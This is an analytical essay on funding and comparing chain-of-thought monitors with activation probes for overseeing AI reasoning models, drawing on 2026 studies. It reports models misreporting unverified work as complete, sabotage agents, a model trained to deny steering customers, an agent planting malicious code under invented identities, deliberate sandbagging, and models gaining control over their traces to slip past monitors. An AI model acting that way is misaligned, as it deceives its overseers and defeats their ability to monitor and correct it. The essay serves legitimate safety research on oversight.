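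Some useful disagreements are between the reasoning trace and the answer, and can be found without examining activations. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes noted in its reasoning that the tools it needed were unavailable, then presented unverified work as complete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) proposes flagging any such divergence for review. In its tests with misleading hints, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of cases, neither text acknowledged it, and the study recommends probes for those. Probes are then a third layer, used only for cases that the two cheaper text checks can't resolve.

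### Duplication and shared failures

The strongest recent results for probes compare them with text monitors that were given agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the results don't show how much probes would add to a trace monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out sabotage. The probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a practical threshold of 1% false alarms, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. A trace monitor might have caught many of the same steps.

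Asking the model directly can also work about as well as using a probe. In the tests on models with hidden goals, the researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most flexible probe. On the sabotage tasks, however, the best probes did better than this method.

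Both methods might fail together. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. They suggest that in the second setting the model takes on a persona that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, its trace would probably contain no sign of the goal either, and adding a trace monitor would not help. An audit that never activates the harmful persona could miss it even with both tools.

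### Different aims and a shared monitor

The people who would have to build joint tools don't always want the same things. At a workshop on trace monitoring in July 2026, some participants wanted to push models towards writing out all their reasoning, and a few supported banning recurrent architectures. An interpretability researcher who attended took nearly the opposite view, arguing that models will always do some computation they don't write down, and preferred to develop better tools for internal states and depend less on traces. The researcher conceded that this was a predictable view for an interpretability specialist, and doubted that existing tools would be enough.

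Banning recurrent designs and building good tools for latent reasoning are partly substitutes, because success at either would reduce the need for the other. Most participants weren't especially worried about deceptive traces, because current models are bad at writing them. The interpretability researcher thought it inconsistent to expect rapid progress in AI and also rely on that weakness.

If models moved to latent reasoning, the probes in a combined monitor might still work. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, and tested methods for detecting when a model had relied on a hint. Probing the activations at the answer was the most consistent method across both kinds of reasoning. The study did not test for sabotage, but it supports using probes as a backup.

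In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) proposes combining ideas from trace and activation monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. He says OpenAI is working on this, but he reports no results. In theory, such a monitor should do at least as well as one that reads only the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that the advantage of an ideal monitor with both sources depends on how much relevant information the activations contain beyond the text.

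Training may not teach a real monitor to use that extra information. If the training labels come from traces, the monitor can get every example right by reading the text and ignoring the activations. It needs examples where researchers know the truth in some other way, such as when they planted the model's goal or when removing a hint changes its answer. Trace researchers already build such tests for their own monitors, and internals researchers could use the same episodes if someone also recorded the activations. A funder with 84 people on traces and 16 on internals has good reason to assign a few people to this shared data, but the evidence doesn't yet justify moving 12 people, as the invented bonus for complements would require.

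## The case for research that pays off however models reason

Supporters of a fourth view would choose individual research outputs, such as a dataset, a monitor or a training procedure, instead of dividing people between two fields. They prefer outputs that keep most of their value whether reasoning turns out to be legible, mixed or latent. For example, test episodes in which researchers know the truth are useful for building both trace monitors and probes. Both fields produce some outputs that would stay useful if the way models reason changed and some that wouldn't, so a funder who looks only at the field can't tell which kind it is paying for.

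### Dominance and regret

Suppose a team can produce one of four outputs, with these invented values.

| Output | Legible | Mixed | Latent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace classifier | 10 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Probe for latent reasoning | 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Test environment | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| General handbook | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One output dominates another if it is worth at least as much in every trajectory and more in at least one. The test environment dominates the handbook, so the funder can reject the handbook without estimating how likely each trajectory is. The test environment doesn't dominate the trace classifier, which is worth more if reasoning stays legible.

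Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same trajectory. If reasoning becomes latent, the classifier yields 1 and the probe would have yielded 10, so the regret from choosing the classifier is 9. A cautious funder might choose the test environment because its largest regret across trajectories is the smallest of any output.

However, that rule doesn't account for how likely each trajectory is. If the legible, mixed and latent trajectories have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the environment is worth 7 and the classifier 6.7. At 70%, 20% and 10%, the environment is still worth 7, but the classifier is worth 8.1. With the mixed trajectory fixed at 20%, the classifier is the better choice if the legible trajectory's probability exceeds about 58%. A funder who is confident about the trajectory and chooses the environment is paying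 for protection it probably won't need.

The funder could also hedge by splitting the team between the classifier and the probe. If half the effort produces half the value, this mix scores 6, 5 and 5.5 across the three trajectories. The environment does better in every trajectory, but the handbook never does better, so being equally useful everywhere isn't a good enough reason to fund something. With square-root returns, half the effort produces 71% of the value, and the same mix scores 8.5, 7.1 and 7.8, beating the environment in every trajectory. Robust outputs may therefore deserve some of the funding but not all of it.

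### Eight outputs in three trajectories

The ratings in the next table are rough judgements of how useful each output would be in 2027 and 2028. They don't account for the output's cost or the number of people already working on it.

| Output | Legible | Mixed | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control infrastructure | High: limits harm that trace monitors miss | High: still works when a trace looks harmless | High: doesn't depend on access to reasoning |
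| Action monitoring | Medium: trace monitors usually catch more | High: catches some acts that the trace doesn't reveal | High: still has evidence when there is no trace |
| Labelled sets of misbehaviour | High: train and test trace monitors | High: help find what each monitor misses | Medium: can train probes, but new labels are harder to get |
| Test environments | High: produce new cases from each new model | High: allow fair comparisons of traces and internals | High: can supply labels without a trace |
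| Trace-reading prompts and classifiers | High: work on current models with little preparation | Medium: miss reasoning that has moved inside | Low: have little to read |
| Probes trained on reasoning-model activations | Medium: cheap to run, but often duplicate text monitors | Medium: fill some gaps, but need upkeep | Low: probably need replacing on a new design |
| Procedure for training probes | Medium: mainly provides a backup | High: produces a new probe for each model | High: needs only activations and labels |
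| Trained people | High: can build monitors and check their results | High: can compare both kinds of evidence | Medium: know the problem but must learn new methods |

Test environments rate at least as high as labelled datasets in every column, but they take more work to build and run, while anyone can use a finished dataset immediately. A funder could sensibly pay for both.

Test environments rate highly wherever reasoning happens, but the ratings assume that models behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. UK AISI drew on interviews with 25 experts for its report on the future of oversight. One disagreement listed in *Loss of Oversight*, a summary by the report's authors, is whether evidence from honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, is meaningful. If models learn to recognise these tests, the environments lose value in all three trajectories.

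### The artefact and the method

The table separates probes from the procedure for training them because the two are likely to stay useful for different lengths of time. A finished probe fits one model, so a new model can make it useless within a day without making the training procedure any less useful.

Trace-reading prompts are more durable in one way, because the same prompt can work on any model that writes readable reasoning. But they would stop working if models began to reason in latent states instead of text.

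Labelled datasets are also partly tied to the model that produced them. Researchers can run old transcripts through a new model to record fresh activations, but the labels may describe only the original model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in one dataset may have contained no real deception, because the model gave the correct answer even though the system prompt called for deception. The probes scored these examples the same as confirmed lies, so they were detecting the kind of prompt the model had received rather than whether it had lied. Environments that can generate and check new cases help guard against this problem, which is another reason to fund them as well as datasets.

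The method may even work better on newer models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on successive versions of OLMo-3, an open family of models. At every number of labels, the error was lower on the versions with further training, including a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, than on the base model. Labels and procedures developed on older models can therefore produce more accurate probes on newer ones, even if every existing probe has to be replaced.

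### Does a probe survive an update?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how well fixed probes worked after changes to two small open models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the 840 tests. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower task, did so in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the technique, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most.

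The information was usually still there. Retrained probes typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a cheaper repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A such that

A · h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe then reads A · h_new instead of the new activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases by a lenient standard, in which a case counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or rose above 0.70.

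AUROC can also miss a practical failure because it measures only how cases rank. Suppose an alarm goes off at a score of 12 and an update raises every score by 2. The ranking is unchanged, but harmless cases that previously scored between 10 and 12 now set off the alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any of the updates.

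The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first phase and in two of nine in the second. The phases used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so it isn't clear why the results differed. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine first-phase tests, again without new labels. A probe therefore takes fairly little work to maintain if someone measures its false alarms after every update. Otherwise, a developer may keep relying on a probe that no longer works as intended.

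### From ordinary models to reasoning models

In practice, it matters a lot whether work on ordinary models carries over to reasoning models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. The same probes were then applied unchanged to reasoning models made by training those base models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the reasoning models.

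This happened even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. If the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, and the two groups of prompts formed round clusters of equal size, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. The four probes kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

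The result is encouraging but narrow. The probes read the user's prompt before the model had reasoned, and the harmfulness of a request is one of the easier things to detect. They also mistakenly flagged many harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. At the default threshold, the rate was 29 to 42% on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind most leading reasoning models, can do more damage to probes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on coding rewards. Refitting the probe at each stage raised the final accuracy to 0.792, which recovered only about half of the loss. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that the direction separating two groups of tasks turned by about 63 degrees after such training (an average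 cosine of about 0.45). *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a fixed SAE and measured a turnover of about 28% in the active features.

However, Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the ones available for those base models had hardly changed from them, with activation cosines of 0.9998 or higher. The amount and kind of training seem to matter more than what it is called. A developer can't know whether a probe will still work on a new model without testing it there.

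Models from different families pose a further problem, because their activation vectors can have different lengths and their numbers don't correspond. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, worked around this with anchors, a shared set of 300 or 600 example texts. Each model processes the anchors once. For a new text with activation vector *u*, they calculate its angle to each anchor's vector *v*:

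s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

This gives one angle per anchor on any model, so a probe trained on one model's angles also works on another model's angles without new labels. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC that probes achieved on their original type of model, but the loss varied widely between datasets. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, AUROC fell only from 96.2% to 95.9%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, which left only about 58% of the above-chance AUROC.

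The evidence that deception probes transfer between models is weaker still. *Rift* (2026) used 48 anchors to move a deception probe from Qwen models to two other small model families. The transfer became more fragile when the researchers controlled for text length, and the models had been told to lie. None of this suggests that a funder could build one deception probe now and rely on it for two years. Procedures for moving, recalibrating and retraining probes are a safer investment.

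Moving a probe to new questions on the same model can be easier. When Boppana and colleagues moved their DeepSeek-R1 probe from general-knowledge questions to science questions, it reached 67.77% accuracy without retraining and 67.78% after further training on 19 of the new questions.

### A direct comparison of written and latent reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026) is the most direct test of whether methods still work when models move to latent reasoning. It compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. One answered immediately, one wrote its reasoning as text, and two used latent reasoning. After reading a question, the latent versions fed the vector from their final layer back in as the next input, repeated this for six steps, and then wrote only an answer.

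The latent versions learned to do this in different ways. In CODI, the latent version learns from a version that writes out its steps, and is trained to reach a similar internal state just before answering. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector into the corresponding written step.

The researchers tested the models on school mathematics and everyday-knowledge questions. They added a hint in which the user suggested the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint only if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Because the hint was correct, the monitor couldn't assume that a matching answer came from the hint.

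At first, the latent models made poor use of hints. In mathematics, a correct hint reduced CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all four versions to exploit hints. The training raised accuracy with a hint above 93% and changed accuracy without one by less than three points.

The researchers compared several monitors. Text classifiers, which are language models trained for the task, read whatever the model wrote. For latent reasoning, the researchers first converted the vectors into words with either SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an internal vector and lists the most likely tokens. Probes read the activations at the answer.

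The table shows average AUROC on the datasets used for training and on new datasets of the same general kind. The scores on the training datasets are calculated by subtracting the reported changes from the scores on the new datasets.

| Reasoning | Monitor | Mathematics: familiar / new | Everyday questions: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Written | Text classifier | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
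| Written | Probe | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| CODI | Text classifier with logit lens | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Text classifier with logit lens | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

Latent reasoning was sometimes as easy to monitor as written reasoning, or easier. On familiar mathematics questions, the best monitors did about equally well on all four versions. On familiar everyday questions, the probe did better on CODI than on the model that wrote out its reasoning. The researchers concluded that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

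Written reasoning helped most when it contradicted the answer. In mathematics, the last calculated number differed from the final answer in 79% of the cases that relied on the hint, compared with 4% of the others. The gap was smaller on everyday questions, where the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the cases that relied on the hint and 7% of the others, because a model can usually find a plausible argument for any sensible option. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the cases that relied on the hint with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text classifier's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

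Turning vectors into text was less reliable than the mathematics scores suggest. On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced near-identical sentences, such as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house", whatever the question. In mathematics, its output was more varied but less useful for monitoring than the logit lens. Training a model to explain its latent steps therefore didn't make it easier to monitor.

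The probe's results on new everyday questions are worse for latent reasoning. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on CODI and by 0.25 on SIM-CoT, where it ended up barely better than guessing, but by only 0.05 with written reasoning. A developer can't know in advance which questions users will ask, so performance on new questions matters more in practice than a high score on familiar data.

The study is good evidence that the procedure for training probes can work on latent models, but only weak evidence that it would expose a complicated plan. The version that did no intermediate reasoning was one of the easiest to probe, so detecting the influence of a hint doesn't require reading a chain of latent steps. A plan that a model develops over hundreds of steps could be much harder to detect. The models were also tiny, none of them was a looped transformer, and the problems they solved take only two or three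 written steps.

### Is someone else already paying?

One objection is that the outputs most likely to be useful however models reason are also the best funded. Companies already need logs, access limits and incident response to protect their customers and their own systems, so one more researcher may add little to this work.

The invented example with 100 researchers can include this. Suppose G people work on robust outputs worth 1.5√G points in either future. The expected value becomes

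2√T + 1.8√M + 1.5√G

The best split is now 42 people on traces, 34 on internals and 24 on robust outputs, which yields 30.8 points instead of 26.9. Robust outputs have the lowest coefficient but still get almost a quarter of the people because returns diminish. Even a funder who was certain of the legible future would assign 18 people to robust outputs.

But this assumes that nobody else is doing the work. If more than 31 people elsewhere already produce the same robust outputs, the funder should add nobody. This objection is strong for ordinary logging and access control. It is weaker for labelled examples of concealment, which are still scarce, and for environments that compare trace monitors and probes on the same episodes. Companies have less commercial reason to pay for either, especially if outside researchers would benefit as much as they would.

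### Harm that actions don't reveal

The other objection is that generic safeguards catch only harm that is visible in what a system does, though they sometimes catch a lot of it. *Rogue AI Agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, describes a UK AISI test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented identities to influence the project's maintainer and then tried to hide its actions. Standard security monitoring caught it. But the attempt involved a series of unusual actions, which action monitoring should be good at catching.

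Suppose instead that an agent doing safety research deliberately produces mediocre work. Each of its decisions might look like an honest researcher's carelessness, so a record of its actions may show nothing wrong. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors usually did better when they could see a model's reasoning as well as its actions. A funder who supported only control infrastructure and action monitoring would give up that advantage while traces are still readable.

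The objection doesn't apply to everything in the table. Researchers can build a test environment, give some agents in it a reason to do poor work, and check whether a trace monitor or a probe can distinguish those agents from honest ones. The environment would be useful in any trajectory and would test for harm that actions don't reveal. But it wouldn't detect anything on its own, so researchers would still have to build monitors, most of which have to read either text or activations.

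## Will models go on reasoning in readable text?

Whether a monitor should read text or activations depends on where future models do their reasoning. Supporters of trace research expect models to keep writing out the important steps of hard tasks for some years, while supporters of internals research expect many of those steps to disappear from the text. Future models may need fewer written steps, learn to control what they write, drift into shorthand, or use a design that passes vectors forward instead of words. These changes have different causes, and one can happen without the others. Most of the public evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI and concerns one model, GPT-6 Astra.

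### Why models still write their reasoning down

The argument from working memory explains why a transformer has to write something during a long task. People can read what it writes because it learned from human writing, which gave it what Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* calls a "natural language prior".

Text is also convenient for training. When a transformer learns from a document, it already has all the words, so it can train on thousands of token predictions in parallel. A model that feeds its own vectors back in as input must finish each step before starting the next, which makes training slower. Reinforcement learning is also more awkward, because the usual method raises the probability of the tokens that led to a correct answer, and a vector passed straight back into the network isn't chosen at random, so it has no probability to raise. Researchers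 can work around this by adding noise to the vectors, but this makes the method more complicated.

Engineers can debug a model by reading its reasoning to see how it went wrong. Pachocki describes traces as an extremely important tool for studying how OpenAI's models apply their training to new situations. Customer demand is probably a weaker reason for developers to keep reasoning readable, because OpenAI has hidden the raw traces from customers since o1-preview. Pachocki says OpenAI did this mainly to avoid pressure to make the traces look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on them. Customers see summaries instead, and even these can be unreliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

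### Why they may write less

A vector of 8,000 16-bit numbers can hold 128,000 bits, while a token holds about 17. No model uses all of that capacity, but a vector could carry forward several of the alternatives that a model discards when it picks a single token.

Written tokens also cost money. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) notes that recurrent depth can reduce the computing needed for each prompt, and that many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. Loops save computing only if they shorten the trace by a larger factor than they lengthen each pass. Suppose a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens, which takes 100,000 layer-steps. If looping doubles the depth to 200 and halves the trace to 500 tokens, the total is the same. If the trace shrinks to 300 tokens, the total falls to 60,000. The more readable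 alternative, a smaller model that reasons for longer, usually costs more, so price competition discourages its use.

The pressure that developers would find hardest to remove comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning begins. Developers measure progress there by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6, which is better.

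draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity become finished models that can do more without writing any reasoning. One plausible reason is that people often leave out their working. To predict the number after "17 times 23 is", a model has to do the multiplication in a single pass. Lower perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, so a developer can't simply give it up to keep traces informative. However, perplexity, model size, training data and release date all tend to change together, and a correlation can't separate their effects.

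Models that get better at reasoning without a chain of thought can still need to write if people also give them longer tasks. Suppose a model can do half an hour of human work without writing and 30 hours with it. If the half-hour figure doubles every four months and the 30-hour figure every six, the first will take almost six years to catch up. If the first doubles every two months instead, it will catch up in about 18 months. In either case, models could act without a written trace much sooner on harmful tasks that need little reasoning.

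### Coconut, Huginn and what followed

Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a latent reasoning model whose name is short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut feeds its own vectors back in as input before it answers in text, as do CODI and SIM-CoT, the small models that followed it. The researchers first trained GPT-2, a small model, on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required searching through possibilities, but worse on school mathematics.

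Huginn still produces text, but it does more computation between tokens by running some of its layers in a loop. Geiping and colleagues (2025) described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, with two before the loop, four inside it and two after it. Running the loop 32 times gives a depth of 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could later run more loops on harder problems without retraining the model.

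No leading developer was publicly known to sell a model of either kind until the reports about Astra in September 2026. By then, researchers had published looped designs for years, as the commentator xuan pointed out in a reaction quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. xuan thought training problems made it unlikely that Astra did the equivalent of 100 ordinary passes before each token. Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's supports that guess. At that depth, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer with extra layers than to Coconut.

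A developer can raise the number of loops much more easily once it has built a looped model and the systems to run it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research similarly warned that OpenAI would be able to increase the recurrence massively. Astra's modest depth is therefore good evidence about reasoning traces in 2026 but weaker evidence about traces in 2028.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning traces contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. The system card describes the drop as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Shorter traces explain only part of the drop, because Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw both the reasoning and the actions.

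The drop was uneven. According to Mowshowitz, monitorability stayed almost perfect on some tests and closely followed Sol's on others, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than before. He found that the decline was concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have reasons not to show its thinking. He accepts that some of the pattern depends on whether a task needs written reasoning.

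OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't shape its trace on request is less likely to be able to disguise it. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and Astra 60.9%. Scores depend on the test, and UK AISI's gave higher ones for both newer models, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

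These scores may overstate how well Astra could control a long trace. Suppose a model has the same chance of slipping in every 100 tokens, and one slip breaks the instruction. Astra's score of 60.9% over 1,000 tokens would then imply a slip rate of about 5% per 100 tokens, compared with 17% for Sol and 33% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. At its rate of 5%, Astra would control fewer than 1% of 10,000-token traces. Real slips won't be this regular, but UK AISI did find that control falls significantly as reasoning gets longer.

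OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read only its trace, but found no sign that it can hide reasoning it needs to write out. In one test, the researchers asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on a coding task. They chose problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. This is the best recent evidence for the argument from working memory, although the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to recognise.

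OpenAI inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a model could write down only the harmless-looking parts of a plan, just as a plotter could keep train schedules in a notebook that the secret police will read. He is right, and the mathematics test doesn't rule this out.

Legibility has also declined, but less. UK AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol, with more unclear phrases, though people can still generally follow it. The institute also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

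Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame describes a UK AISI simulation in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found the opposite in most settings. OpenAI's documentation neither explains the simulation's result nor gives the number of records, so the result may not hold more widely. Two models from one family may miss the same things, or the monitor may have accepted the excuses it read.

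### Does reinforcement learning make traces easier to control?

In March 2026, six months before Astra, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain keywords. The controllability score was the share of traces that followed the instruction.

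Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote in their traces that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in an open model, the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

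That last result suggested that the main method for building reasoning models also protected their traces. But Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 joint paper and then a researcher at OpenAI, said that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the possible influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. As proxies for monitorability, the researchers used a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and the controllability of its chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. The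 researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale up to more intelligent systems.

The March and November findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo-3 model practised only mathematics, and a model can lose the ability to follow instructions in its trace if following them never affects its reward. A leading model also learns to use tools, obey long lists of instructions and communicate with other agents, so its training is more likely to reward adjusting its writing to a reader. Data written by other models might have a similar effect by providing examples of reasoning written to follow instructions. These results don't directly support either mechanism, but other research also suggests that training data matters. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that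 traces became more monitorable early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers for some training data but not for others, and that the diversity of the data was critical.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that earlier studies also disagreed about reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale OpenAI then used. A forecast that assumes reinforcement learning always raises or always lowers monitorability is therefore unlikely to be reliable.

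In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past monitors, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. *The First Few Tokens Matter* also found that the relationship varied. The November study is strong evidence that two warning signs are rising, but how much this weakens monitoring is much less certain.

### Capability, architecture or training pressure?

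The cause of Astra's decline matters for forecasting because some causes are easier to reverse than others. Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the trace. He said controllability was strongly correlated with capability without chain of thought across a few generations of models. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, some of which developers have to supervise. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Improved pretraining also makes them much smarter without written reasoning.

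General capability probably explains a large part of the change. This explanation fits the link with perplexity and the fact that the decline began before the model that prompted the debate. Controllability rose from 1.7% to 16.1% between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a few generations are a small sample, and almost everything about the models changed from one to the next.

Mowshowitz thinks the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. Given Astra's general abilities, he would have expected it to solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that take people five to nine minutes. UK AISI estimated about 31 minutes, but warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, in which case the true gap would be smaller. Mowshowitz also notes that apparently nobody predicted such a decline. This is weak evidence for another cause, since forecasters had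 only a few earlier models to go on.

The obvious alternative explanation for Astra's gain is a change in architecture. Pachocki's limit makes a large direct effect from depth less likely, but it compares Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, its immediate predecessor. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within the limit and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's gain came from architecture without knowing the depth of both models. The earlier rise in controllability is harder to attribute to recurrence, unless Sol used it too.

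Accidental training pressure could also make reasoning traces harder to monitor. OpenAI tries not to grade traces, but it has disclosed that it accidentally did so in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

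Training pressure can also affect a reasoning trace that nobody grades. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrated two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each token depends on those before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning.

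This kind of indirect pressure fits Pachocki's first reason, and Korbak's statement rules out only direct pressure. It would also explain why controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, although a general gain in ability could too. On balance, capability best explains the growth in no-CoT reasoning, while indirect pressure may explain a substantial share of the growth in controllability. Architecture has probably contributed less so far.

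Mowshowitz argues that the capability explanation is the worst case, and that if it is the only cause, trace monitoring is unlikely to last another year without active improvement. Developers can change how they grade answers or how often they run a loop much more easily than they can stop making models smarter. But his forecast is too pessimistic if it means traces will stop being useful, because Astra still had to write out its reasoning for long problems. The forecast is more plausible for short harmful acts, and for any safety argument that treats a clean trace as proof of good behaviour.

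### Outside OpenAI

UK AISI had reached a similar conclusion before Astra's release. In its May 2026 report, summarised in *Loss of Oversight*, it found that current oversight depends on features that AI systems happen to have today, many of which are likely to erode. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and judged that, without intervention, it probably would. AISI considered the reasoning trace the most informative signal for monitoring, but one under significant pressure. It judged methods based on model internals promising but not mature enough to compensate.

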